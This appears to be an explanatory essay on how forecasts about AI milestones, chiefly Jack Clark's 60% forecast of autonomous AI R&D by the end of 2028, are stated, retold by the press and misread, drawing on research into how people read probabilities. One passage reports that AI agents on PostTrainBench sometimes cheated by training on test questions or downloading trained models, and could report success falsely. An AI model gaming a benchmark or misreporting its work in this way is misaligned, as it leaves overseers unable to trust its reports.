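# How Public Forecasts About AI Are Read and Misread

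## What does a forecast about AI consist of?

A forecast about artificial intelligence is a claim about how likely some development in the field is, usually by some date. AI companies, research groups, survey teams and forecasting websites all publish such forecasts. Most concern large milestones. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though there is no generally agreed definition. Another is automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems, with little or no human work. People in the field call a forecast of when a milestone will arrive an AI timeline. The public mostly sees these forecasts as short phrases, such as "60% by the end of 2028" or "AGI by 2030", and people can use the same phrase to express quite different beliefs.

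### The parts of a complete forecast

A complete forecast has six parts: the event and its definition, the deadline, the probability, any condition it rests on, the person whose belief it is, and a way to settle afterwards whether it came true. An invented forecaster, Rivera, might cram all six into one clumsy sentence on 31 December 2026:

> I, Rivera, give a 53% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will finish at least 90 of 100 software projects without human help, where each project would take a skilled engineer a month. This forecast applies only if no government halts the training of larger models. I accept the verdict of these three auditors on whether it came true.

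Without its definition, the forecast gives a 53% chance that AI will "do software engineering" by the end of 2030. Readers could take that to mean anything from a better coding assistant to empty offices. Everyday words can be as ambiguous as "AGI". FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, will "expand to London". That could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these come months apart. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what counted as selling regularly, or even as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide.

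Rivera gives the milestone a 53% chance by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2040, so reporting a "53% chance that AI will do this" without the deadline misstates her view. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner call a forecast without a time frame "absurd" in a passage from *Superforecasting* quoted by Econlib (2015). They explain that honest people still make such forecasts because speaker and listeners share a rough, unspoken idea of the period, so nothing seems to be missing at the time, but as the years pass everyone remembers the period differently.

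Without the probability, Rivera merely "expects" the milestone by the end of 2030, which could mean 53% or 95%. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave no probability in March 2025 when it told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis from late 2025, had to fill in the missing parts of this forecast before assessing it. Some of the company's statements ("we expect") sounded like more than 50% and others ("could") like something over 25%, so the author settled on about 50%. The author also had to propose what would count, chiefly AI that can carry out virtually all AI R&D without human help, and a date by which the forecast would clearly have failed, the start of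 July 2027. These additions made it possible to compare the 50% attributed to Anthropic with the author's own probability for the same forecast, which was about 6%.

The condition is easy to overlook, but removing it can change which outcome is more likely. Suppose Rivera thinks there is a 20% chance that some government will halt the training of larger models, and that a halt would push the milestone past 2030. Her probability without the condition is then 0.8 × 53%, or about 42%. The milestone is now less likely than not to arrive by 2030, though she has not changed her mind about anything. Real forecasts can have more demanding conditions. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives its forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Repeating the dates without those words turns a forecast of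 how fast AI could progress into a forecast of how fast it will. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, includes "forecasting 'could' instead of 'will'" in his list of 14 common mistakes about AGI timelines (80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026).

Without Rivera's name, the 53% starts to look like a fact about the world or the consensus of a profession. Sometimes a published date is nobody's belief, because a model produced it. Eli Lifland helped build the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, but he does not simply adopt its output. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that, as of January 2026, his date for a 50% chance of full coding automation was about a year and a half later than the model's. His date for AI that outdoes top human experts was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he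 thought the model left out things that would speed up the final stretch. An organisation's forecast may also differ from what its employees believe. Redwood Research cautions that Anthropic's official forecast does not mean that most of its employees share it.

Finally, if nobody has said how to settle the question, two people can look at the same AI system in January 2031 and both claim to have been right. For this reason, Metaculus, a forecasting website where moderators vet the questions, requires written resolution criteria. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* call for defined terms, an explicit date, rulings on edge cases and a fallback in case a data source stops publishing. They also borrow Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant, given the question, could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by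 its human creators?" does badly on this test because nobody has explained how to tell one AI goal from another. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also includes a check that the headline question covers exactly what the criteria underneath it cover.

A forecast can include a definition, a probability and a deadline and still be unclear. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, someone defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. That forecast is more complete than most, but people who replied still asked whether to count every individual job or only every type of job, what it means to "replace" a worker, and how a bet on it would work.

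### A probability for something that happens once

Rivera's 53% is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief that something will happen, stated as a probability. Many familiar risk figures come instead from counting past cases. For example, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the annual risk of dying in a flood in the United States as 1 in 8 million, the kind of figure that comes from counting deaths in a population. Rivera's figure can't be reached this way, because there are no past cases of the first AI system to finish 90 of 100 month-long projects.

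Whether such one-off events have probabilities at all is an old dispute. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes were among the sceptics, as Mellers and colleagues note, and the usual reply is that every event is unique in some respect, so that even a frequency depends on someone's choice of which cases belong together. Forecasters mostly get round the dispute by keeping score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who gave a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would remain Syria's president to the end of 2016 scores 0.16 if he stays and 0.36 if he goes. (Some versions of the formula also add the gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles both figures.)

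Rivera will score 0.22 if her milestone arrives by the end of 2030 and 0.28 if it does not, so we will learn very little about her skill from that one result. A long run of forecasts is a better test, because about 53% of the things she calls 53% likely should happen. The best evidence that people can do this for one-off events comes from tournaments that the research arm of the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers on the winning team gave probabilities for more than 500 geopolitical events, and their combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. The tournaments lasted four years, so they cannot show how well anyone forecasts AI a decade ahead.

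In another passage from Econlib, Tetlock and Gardner report that the very best forecasters in the same tournaments lost accuracy when researchers rounded their numbers to the nearest 5 percentage points, while ordinary forecasters lost little even at the nearest 20. So "53%" may be more informative than "about half" if Rivera is one of the very best forecasters.

### One set of beliefs, several dates

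Her 53% is a summary of something longer. Behind it stand her probabilities for each period, all under the same condition about governments:

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031 | 7% | 60% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 85% |
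| Later or never | 15% | |

The right-hand column holds cumulative probabilities, which are running totals of the column beside it. Rivera gives the milestone an 8% chance of arriving *in* 2030 and a 53% chance of arriving *by the end of* 2030, so confusing the two changes the number more than sixfold. "By 2030" is also ambiguous, because it could mean by the start of the year (45%) or by the end (53%), and only the second figure is above even odds.

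Her modal year, the single year she thinks most likely, is 2027, but she also thinks it 80% likely that the milestone will *not* arrive that year. These beliefs are consistent because the modal year only has to be more likely than any other single year, and when a forecaster spreads belief over decades, a fairly small probability can be enough. The mode also depends on how the years are grouped. If 2032–2040 counts as one period, it gets 25%, more than 2027, although each of its years gets less than 3%.

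*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Grouped by US presidential term, the distribution puts 28% on the current term and 35% on the next, which is the most likely one.

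The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. Rivera's running total is 45% at the end of 2029 and 53% a year later, so her median falls in 2030, around mid-August if she spreads that year's 8% evenly. A median can move later just because time passes without the milestone, which matters when people report that a forecaster has "pushed back" a date. Suppose 2027 passes without the milestone and Rivera learns nothing else. That removes the 20% she gave to 2027 and leaves 80 points. Half of those fall by the end of 2031, so her median moves there, more than a year later than before.

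The median is the 50th percentile. The 10th percentile is the date by which she gives the milestone a 10% chance, which is the middle of 2027. Her 90th percentile is after 2040 and may not exist, since she has not said how much of the last 15% is "later" and how much is "never". Her 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, would therefore run from mid-2027 to an unknown date after 2040. Even Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines, has an interval that runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

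To compute the mean, or ordinary average, a forecaster multiplies each possible date by its probability and adds up the results, but "never" has no date to multiply. Treating "never" as infinitely far away makes the mean infinite, however small the probability, and treating it as no date at all leaves the mean undefined. The forecaster can avoid this problem by averaging only the cases in which the milestone arrives. If Rivera's last 15% is all "never", this conditional mean is early 2031. If 5 of those 15 percentage points are assigned to 2060 instead, it moves to late 2032, while her median stays the same.

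The phrase "I have a two-year timeline" doesn't specify which statistic the speaker has in mind. Koby Lewis discussed it in a short note on the forum LessWrong, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026). He first assumed the phrase referred to the mean, then realized that any probability on "never" rules that out. He guesses that most speakers intend the median, because Metaculus and several other well-known sources define their figures that way, but he allows that some may intend the conditional mean or no particular statistic. One reader replied, "I am usually thinking in terms of mode", and added that this tends to make timelines look shorter.

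Rivera could truthfully give several different timelines from the same forecast. Counting from the end of 2026, her mode is under a year away, her median a little over three and a half years, and her conditional mean about four. Two years is her 35th percentile, which hardly anyone would think to report. When a stranger says "two years", it might mean a 50% chance by then if the speaker is quoting a median, 90% if it is a 90th percentile, or something nearer Kokotajlo's 27% if it is a mode.

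This confusion also occurs outside casual talk. One reader of the AI Futures Project complained that its forecasters expected a superhuman coder later than AGI, which would make no sense. The table gave the most likely year for AGI (2029 for Kokotajlo, 2028 for Lifland) but the median year for the coder (2030 and 2033). The reply was, "The first is a mode. The second is a median." When forecasters give the same statistic for the same event, differences between their numbers reflect real disagreement. For example, *AI Timelines* (2023) gives three researchers' medians for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs as 4, 13 and 40 years.

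### Where meaning gets lost

Misunderstanding can start with the forecaster's own wording, such as "two years" without a statistic such as the median, or "we expect" without a number. It can also start when someone repeats the forecast. Someone could quote Rivera's 2027 accurately but omit the 20%, and so attribute to her a prediction that she thinks will probably fail. Readers can also misread a forecast that is complete and faithfully repeated. Ord suspects that academics hope people will take a named year as the median, while most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, but he offers no measurements. Researchers have tested how people read probabilities about weather, climate and elections far more often than how they read forecasts about AI.

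## What did the forecast of "60% by the end of 2028" claim?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes a newsletter about AI research called Import AI. In *Import AI 455*, published on 4 May 2026, he argued that AI systems will soon be able to build new AI systems without human help. He gave this a probability of about 60% by the end of 2028 and made clear that the belief was his own. News sites in several countries repeated the number. Clark described the event in more than one way and gave no rules for deciding afterwards whether it had happened, so the main difficulty with the forecast is working out what he was giving 60% to.

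### Clark's own wordings

Clark stated the forecast at the start of the essay, again near the end, and once more in a thread on X:

- At the start he gave "60%+" to "no-human-involved AI R&D", which he explained as "an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor".
- Near the end he gave "~60%" to automated AI R&D, by which he meant that a frontier model "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself".
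- On X he gave 60% to "recursive self-improvement".

The version at the start is easier to satisfy than the one near the end. It doesn't require a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, and "could plausibly" is weaker than "is able to". Suppose that in 2028 a company's engineers think their newest model would have a 40% chance of building its successor on its own. Most people would accept that it could plausibly do so, but nobody would be justified in saying that it is able to. The opening version should therefore get the higher probability, and Clark's "60%+" for it is slightly higher than his "~60%" for the later one. But he probably regarded the two versions as saying the same thing.

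Both explanations concern what a system *can* do, but the opening sentence also describes "no-human-involved AI R&D" as something that "happens", which sounds like an activity. The capability could exist without the activity. For example, a company could have a model that can train its successor but never let it try, because a frontier training run is very expensive and the company would rather keep its researchers in charge.

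Neither explanation requires the successor to be better than the model that built it. Clark may have thought the improvement was implied, because he mentioned it a few days later in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He predicted that by the end of 2028 there would "more likely than not" be an AI system that people could tell to "Make a better version of yourself", and that it would do so "completely autonomously". The forecast in the interview therefore requires a better successor and gives a probability above 50% rather than 60%.

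### What the essay left open

Clark thought AI could already automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering", such as writing code, launching experiments and making training run faster. But he said it was "not yet clear" how much of AI research it could automate. Research includes coming up with ideas, and his sense was that AI could not yet produce radical new ones.

He reached 60% anyway because he thought the field needs few radical ideas. In his account, people mostly make progress by taking a system that works, scaling up some part of it, seeing what breaks and fixing that. Inventions like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come only occasionally. A fairly uncreative AI could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly than a creative one.

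Clark's evidence came mostly from public benchmarks, and the one closest to the forecast was PostTrainBench. In this test, AI agents fine-tune small existing models, training them further to do better on particular tasks. In spring 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, against 51% for the versions made by human researchers. Clark called this "already quite meaningful". Fine-tuning an existing model is still a long way from training a frontier model from scratch.

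Clark allowed for this gap by expecting smaller demonstrations first. He did not expect the milestone in 2026, but thought a model could train its successor from end to end "within a year or two", "certainly" as a proof of concept with a non-frontier model. He thought frontier models might be harder because they cost far more and take many people working extremely hard.

He gave a 30% chance for 2027, and only "if you had to push me". He hesitated because he thought AI research requires some creativity, which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way. If the milestone had not been reached by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current way of building AI has some fundamental deficiency and that people would have to invent a way past it. Much of the other 40% therefore presumably falls on dates that depend on somebody having a new idea, so the forecast does not imply that the milestone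 would be reached by 2029 at the latest.

### How the press retold it

News sites generally copied the number correctly but changed the event. Axios reported a "60%+ chance of an AI model fully training its successor". This version requires a model to train its successor, not just be able to, so the model's owner must also hand over a training run. Suppose Clark thought that, given a capable model, there was a 75% chance of some company doing this by the end of 2028. The event Axios described would then have a probability of 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, making it less likely than not. The change was partly excusable because Clark himself had written "happens".

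The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* kept the capability, describing a system that "can" train a successor, but made it "a more powerful successor". That is stricter than the essay's wording, though it agrees with what Clark told Axios. *Anthropic*, on the Russian site the-geek.ru, weakened the claim. It first mentioned a system able to train the next model autonomously, then explained that the model would set research tasks, run experiments and "take part in" training a stronger successor. Taking part is a very weak requirement, which Anthropic's Claude models had already met. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Clark and his Anthropic colleague Marina Favaro, reported that the models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May.

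ForkLog's *Anthropic co-founder forecasts ‘self-developing AI’ by 2028* made the most changes. Its opening sentence said such systems might reach "the market", although Clark had not forecast a product. It listed five things the model would do independently, beginning with setting research goals, which is close to the part of the job Clark was least sure about. It also gave the 60% chance as "over the next two years", which, counted from May 2026, leaves out the last eight months of his forecast. Clark wrote that he didn't know how to "wrap my head around it", but ForkLog quoted him as not knowing how to "process it", probably because his words were translated into Russian and back.

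These articles show what writers published, and nobody appears to have measured what readers understood by Clark's forecast. One writer did describe his own reading, in TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it*. He admitted that he had never heard of recursive self-improvement before that week. He took Clark's "Make a better version of yourself" to mean an AI "smart enough to fully understand itself", which would rewrite itself to remove every weakness. Clark had not said that the AI would understand itself. This is only one journalist's reading, so it is little evidence of how often other people make the same assumption.

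### "By the end of 2028" and "by 2028"

Several retellings also left out the words "the end of". MindStudio's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark*, a post on a software company's blog, has "by 2028" in the headline and "by end of 2028" in the text. ForkLog's headline also has "by 2028", as does the subtitle of *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford*, a listener's account of a talk Clark gave later that month.

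Someone who takes "by 2028" to mean "before 2028 begins" will think Clark gave 60% to the period ending on 31 December 2027. He gave 30% for 2027, so this reading seems to double his figure. The doubling is exact if his "2027 probability" covered all the time up to the end of 2027, but may not be if it covered that year alone.

The two readings of the 30% are equivalent if he gave no chance at all to 2026. But "I don't expect this to happen in 2026" is compatible with a small chance, so suppose he gave the rest of 2026 a 5% chance. If the 30% is a running total, it includes that 5%, and 2027 itself gets 25%. If the 30% belongs to 2027 alone, the running total at the end of that year is 35%. Reading "60% by 2028" strictly therefore inflates his forecast by a factor of 2 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. Both errors are serious, because they imply he thought it would probably happen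 by then, when he thought it probably wouldn't.

Media reports also changed the meaning of the 30% figure. the-geek.ru treated it as the cumulative probability through the end of 2027. The Decoder wrote "30 percent by 2027", which, read strictly, means a 30% chance of it happening in the remaining eight months of 2026, when Clark had said he did not expect it.

As a running total, the 30% by the end of 2027 also gives a rough median. The remaining 30 points fall in 2028, and if they are spread evenly over the year, the total reaches 50% around the end of August. The same arithmetic gives about 40% by early May 2028, the two-year mark, so "60% over the next two years" is about one and a half times what the essay's numbers imply.

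NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quotes Clark's October 2026 newsletter, in which he wrote that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) was now more likely to "become possible in 2027", whereas he had previously thought 2028 more likely. He probably meant his median, since in May he had given the two years roughly equal probability, so neither stood out as the single most likely year. A median in 2027 would mean that his probability of full RSI by the end of that year had risen from 30% to at least 50%, but the quoted passage contains no number.

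His reasons followed from the essay. In May he had held back from predicting 2027 because AI had not shown much creativity. By October he was pointing to mathematical results that looked creative and to a new test of "research taste", the judgement involved in designing experiments and reading their results. The test had eight tasks taken from AI development, and the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat a baseline set by human experts at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. The test did not cover choosing which problem to work on, which Anthropic had said in June that people still did better. NDTV's headline changed "in 2027" to "By 2027", which in October 2026 could mean within three months.

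### What is recursive self-improvement?

On X and in October, Clark used the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) in his forecast, but people use it for several different events. In the loosest use, it covers any help that AI gives to AI research. Axios applied it to AI "speeding up the research and development of AI itself", which Anthropic said it was already seeing. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI also claimed to see "early signs" of RSI in its systems. If the term has this loose meaning, the companies' claims imply that RSI is already happening, and there is no need to forecast it for 2028.

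The June essay from Anthropic has a much more demanding definition, an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Clark and Favaro added that "we are not there yet" and that RSI was not inevitable. They sketched three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the development while people still choose directions and judge results, or AI systems start building their successors. Their evidence suggested that the world was "likely heading into" the second. This is more cautious than Clark's headline sentence in May, but it doesn't contradict his 60%, since people could choose the directions for a while and then stop. Outlook Business' headline, *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, reported something that Clark and Favaro had explicitly denied. Fortune (2026) did mention autonomous successors but described them as arriving "without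 humans driving each step", which could still mean that humans drive some steps.

Building one successor is enough to meet the June definition. But "recursive" suggests repetition, and Clark sometimes used it that way. In a lecture at Oxford on 20 May, published as an essay in *Import AI 458*, he described a system that could develop its own successor, "thus kicking off a process of recursive self-improvement". In this usage, RSI follows the first successor. He thought this could happen "within the next two years, and possibly sooner". Later in the talk he predicted for December 2028, without giving a probability, that AI systems "are able to autonomously design their own successor systems". Someone who heard only the lecture would not have known that two weeks earlier he had put the chance of this not happening at about 40%.

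Clark's 60% forecast covered one generation of AI building AI, but his May essay also discussed many. When he wrote about the dangers, he calculated that a safety technique that is 99.9% accurate would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 60% accurate after 500.

Repeated rounds need not get faster, either. A year before the essay, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 406*, summarised work by Forethought, a research organisation, that treated a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress speeds up dramatically, as a possible consequence of AI systems automating AI research. It depended on whether the feedback from better AI "could overcome diminishing returns". If each new model does research 10% faster than its predecessor, but the next improvement takes 30% more work to find, AI will still be building AI, but each round will take about 18% longer than the one before (1.3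 ÷ 1.1).

In an older meaning of the term, the AI changes itself. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could improve their own design, and in 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had in mind an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. A short forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls this "hard" RSI. The AI keeps its memories and goals but gives itself a better architecture, which may be impossible with neural networks. In "easy" RSI, AI researchers replace human ones and train a new model, as if GPT-5 were to train GPT-6. Clark's essay is about the easy kind, and TechRadar's writer seems to have imagined the hard kind. The two kinds raise different worries. According to the post, a new model could have different goals from the model that trained it, whereas hard RSI preserves the goals by definition.

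One reply to the post described what was forecast as a continuum, since Claude already writes much of the code used to improve Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The question would then be how little human involvement there must be for the forecast to count as fulfilled.

### Four systems that might exist in 2028

The differences are easier to see with particular cases. Suppose that one of the following four systems exists at the end of 2028 and is the most impressive of its kind:

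- **The tuner** fine-tunes a small model that somebody else built, without help.
- **The small builder** is well behind the frontier, but trains an improved version of itself from scratch, without help.
- **The supervised builder** is a frontier model that designs and trains a better frontier model. People approve the computing budget and do nothing else.
- **The runaway** is a frontier model that builds a better one without any human involvement. The new model builds a better one still in less time, and so on.

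| System | Start of essay: "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" | End of essay: frontier model "able to autonomously train a successor" | Axios interview: makes "a better version" of itself, "completely autonomously" | RSI as accelerating rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuner | No, the small model is not its successor | No | No | No |
| Small builder | Yes, read literally | No, not a frontier model | Yes | No |
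| Supervised builder | Depends on whether approving a budget makes humans "involved" | Probably yes | Depends on whether approval spoils "completely" | No, one round only |
| Runaway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The small builder satisfies the opening sentence as written, but Clark probably wouldn't count it as fulfilling his forecast, because he said a non-frontier example was likely to come sooner. His closing wording is a better guide to what he meant.

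The supervised builder would cause the most argument, and it is also quite a likely way for the milestone to be reached. Few companies would let a model spend a fortune on computing without a person's approval. Clark could point to his own wording and say that the model was *able* to do everything itself and that the approval was a formality. A critic could reply that "no-human-involved", also Clark's wording, excludes even that approval, and that deciding which training runs are worth the money is an important part of AI research.

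The same forecaster could, without contradiction, give the tuner a 98% chance by the end of 2028, the small builder 85%, the supervised builder 60% and the runaway 15%. Newspapers could report any of these numbers as the chance of "AI that improves itself".

### Did the critics disagree about the same thing?

Some critics clearly disagreed with the substance of the forecast. The Decoder reports a reply from Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, who expected models to take over the work of junior research scientists but not "research taste and creativity" or the ability to put together a long-term research agenda. Clark had named the same weakness in his own argument. Clark and Bradley differed over how far AI could get without creativity and how soon it might become creative.

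Much of the reaction to the June essay was not about probability. According to Outlook Business, David Sacks, a former adviser to Donald Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of warning about RSI and then racing ahead anyway. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, dismissed the company's talk of a pause as "cost-free" rhetoric before a stock market listing. We can't infer from either complaint how likely they thought it was that a frontier model would train its successor by the end of 2028. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, as being "not that RSI pilled compared to some of y'all". That remark is at least about the forecast, but it would be hard to turn it into a number or to say which event he had in mind.

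Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, quoted Clark's opening sentence accurately in *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* and put his own estimate below 10%. His estimate was for "human-free recursive, e2e self-improvement" ("e2e" is short for "end to end"), so it can't be compared directly with Clark's 60%. Rao set a strict standard, under which the AI would need reliable control over everything from forming hypotheses to checking the finished successor. He listed allocating scarce computing power and making "safety-critical deployment decisions" among the abilities that AI had yet to demonstrate. The supervised builder would fail Rao's test, though it would probably pass Clark's closing one.

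Some of Rao's arguments apply only to his stricter event. He pointed out that chips, memory, electricity and data centres limit how fast each generation of models can follow the last. Those limits are a good reason to doubt the runaway, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one frontier model will be able to train one successor by the end of 2028.

Other arguments count against both. Rao noted that agents taking PostTrainBench sometimes cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or downloading an already trained model. An agent that cheats this way while building its successor may report success without having built one. He also thought that frontier research depends on judgement and unwritten knowledge that AI systems lack, and he called the step from automating parts of AI engineering to building a frontier successor by 2028 "under-argued". So he and Clark really do disagree,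 although both expect AI to write much of the code and speed up human researchers.

We can't tell from Rao's 8% how much he and Clark really disagree, because he gave no probability for Clark's event. Suppose he would give Clark's closing version a 50% chance, and his own stricter version a 16% chance of also happening in time if Clark's does. That gives 8%, and only 10 of the 52 points between him and Clark come from disagreement about how likely Clark's version is. If he would instead give Clark's version a 12% chance, and the stricter one a two-in-three chance of following, the result is still 8%, but 48 of the 52 points come from that disagreement. Rao's objections to the engineering evidence make the second case more plausible, but he could have settled the question by also giving a probability for Clark's version.

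A commenter on Rao's post wished for a definition of RSI "that we could check" and tried three. If RSI meant beating the human baseline on PostTrainBench, it might well happen by 2028. If it meant AI making some parts of AI research ten times faster, it had probably happened already. If it meant that a future Claude model, "Opus 7", could create a better "Opus 8", the commenter couldn't see how anyone would find out, since Anthropic was "obviously not going to try that out". The third definition is the closest to what Clark wrote.

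## What do people hear when told "60%", "likely" or "could"?

Even if Clark had defined exactly what would count as an AI training its own successor, his readers would still have had to work out what he meant by 60%. Psychologists do not appear to have tested how people read such numbers in forecasts about AI, but they have spent decades testing how people read probabilities, given as numbers or words, about rain, elections, football and laptop batteries. Some of the mistakes they found depend on the subject and could not occur in quite the same form with AI, but others come from the wording and would probably occur with any subject.

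### Thirty per cent of what?

In autumn 2002, researchers asked 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Participants picked the best of three readings: it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports that about two-thirds of New Yorkers chose "30% of days like tomorrow", which is what meteorologists mean. Only a fifth to a third of people in the other four cities chose it, and "30% of the time" was the most popular choice there.

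The most common misreading is that it will rain for 30% of the time, which treats rain as certain and only its hours as in doubt. But this mistake made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, people who thought the percentage referred to days said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who thought it referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to the region.

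Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the missing reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. A forecast for a single day doesn't name one, so people supply their own. A psychiatrist discovered the same confusion after telling patients on Prozac that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. He meant that three to five in ten patients would develop one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

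Years of hearing such forecasts helped only slightly. Dutch forecasts had included the chance of rain since 1975, while the Greek mass media did not report it at all, yet most people in both Amsterdam and Athens misunderstood it. Across the five cities, people who had lived with these forecasts for more of their lives were more likely to choose the days, but the correlation was only 0.2. New Yorkers may not be typical of Americans. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn said many people take a 20% chance of rain to mean 20% of the area or 20% of the time. Experts have sometimes added to the confusion, as when the Dutch weather institute's website explained a 30–70% chance as both "possible" and "in some places".

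The percentages depend partly on which answers are offered. In a 1980 study, 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, could choose the time, the area, or one of two longer answers that spelled out a 30% chance of rain. Only 3% chose the time and 3% chose the area. Most (56%) chose a 30% chance of rain *somewhere* in the forecast area, but the answer the researchers counted as correct was a 30% chance at any one point. That majority understood the probability but had the wrong event in mind, much like the readers who thought Clark was forecasting a model that had already trained its successor.

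An AI milestone can't happen for 60% of the time or in 60% of the region, so those two misreadings of weather forecasts should not carry over. But readers may still look for something that the 60% could be a percentage of. They could take "a 60% chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2028" to mean that AI will be doing 60% of AI research by then. This mistake is easy to make because AI companies also publish percentages of that kind, such as the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. Readers could also think that 60% of researchers expect the milestone. Several people in New York and Berlin misread a 30% chance of rain this way, thinking that three out of ten meteorologists believed it would rain.

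Gigerenzer and colleagues' remedy is to state the reference class by telling people that some rain follows about three in ten such forecasts. The first AI system to train its own successor has no equivalent of "days like tomorrow" to count, but the class could instead be everything to which the forecaster gives 60%, about six in ten of which should happen. Meteorology also has an older definition that needs no reference class, under which a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 3/10 would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains. Clark's 60% would then mean that he would be equally happy with $60 for certain or $100 if the milestone is reached in time.

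### A chance of winning and a share of the vote

Election forecasts are closer to AI forecasts than the weather is, because each election happens only once. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 members of a survey panel a forecast for an imaginary US Senate race. One candidate shared the participant's views. Some participants saw that candidate's projected share of the vote, some saw the probability of winning, and some saw both. The researchers calculated the two figures from the same simulated polls, in which 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. The average answers were:

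| Forecast on the screen | Vote share that participants expected | Chance of winning that participants gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% expected a landslide, although the polls behind it implied a ten-point win. They also put the candidate's chance of winning below the 87% they had just read. This is partly because many participants did not separate vote share from the chance of winning. In the whole sample, 38% gave the same number for both. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of the number they had seen.

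Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment showed people to be underconfident when they see probabilities, which he thought contradicted the paper's main claim. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and saw no evidence for this. But people who saw 87% answered about 70%, which supports Silver, and the same people overestimated the vote share by almost ten points, which supports Westwood and colleagues. Although participants who saw a probability gave a lower one when asked, they also said they were more certain who would win, by about 7% on average, than those who saw a vote share.

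Marking down a forecast's probability may not have been a mistake, because forecasters often underestimate the error in polls and many people remembered the forecasts of a Clinton victory in 2016. People can also register a probability when they have a reason to. In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a voting game for money and then report the probability they had seen in each round. Fewer than 200 ever reported it incorrectly.

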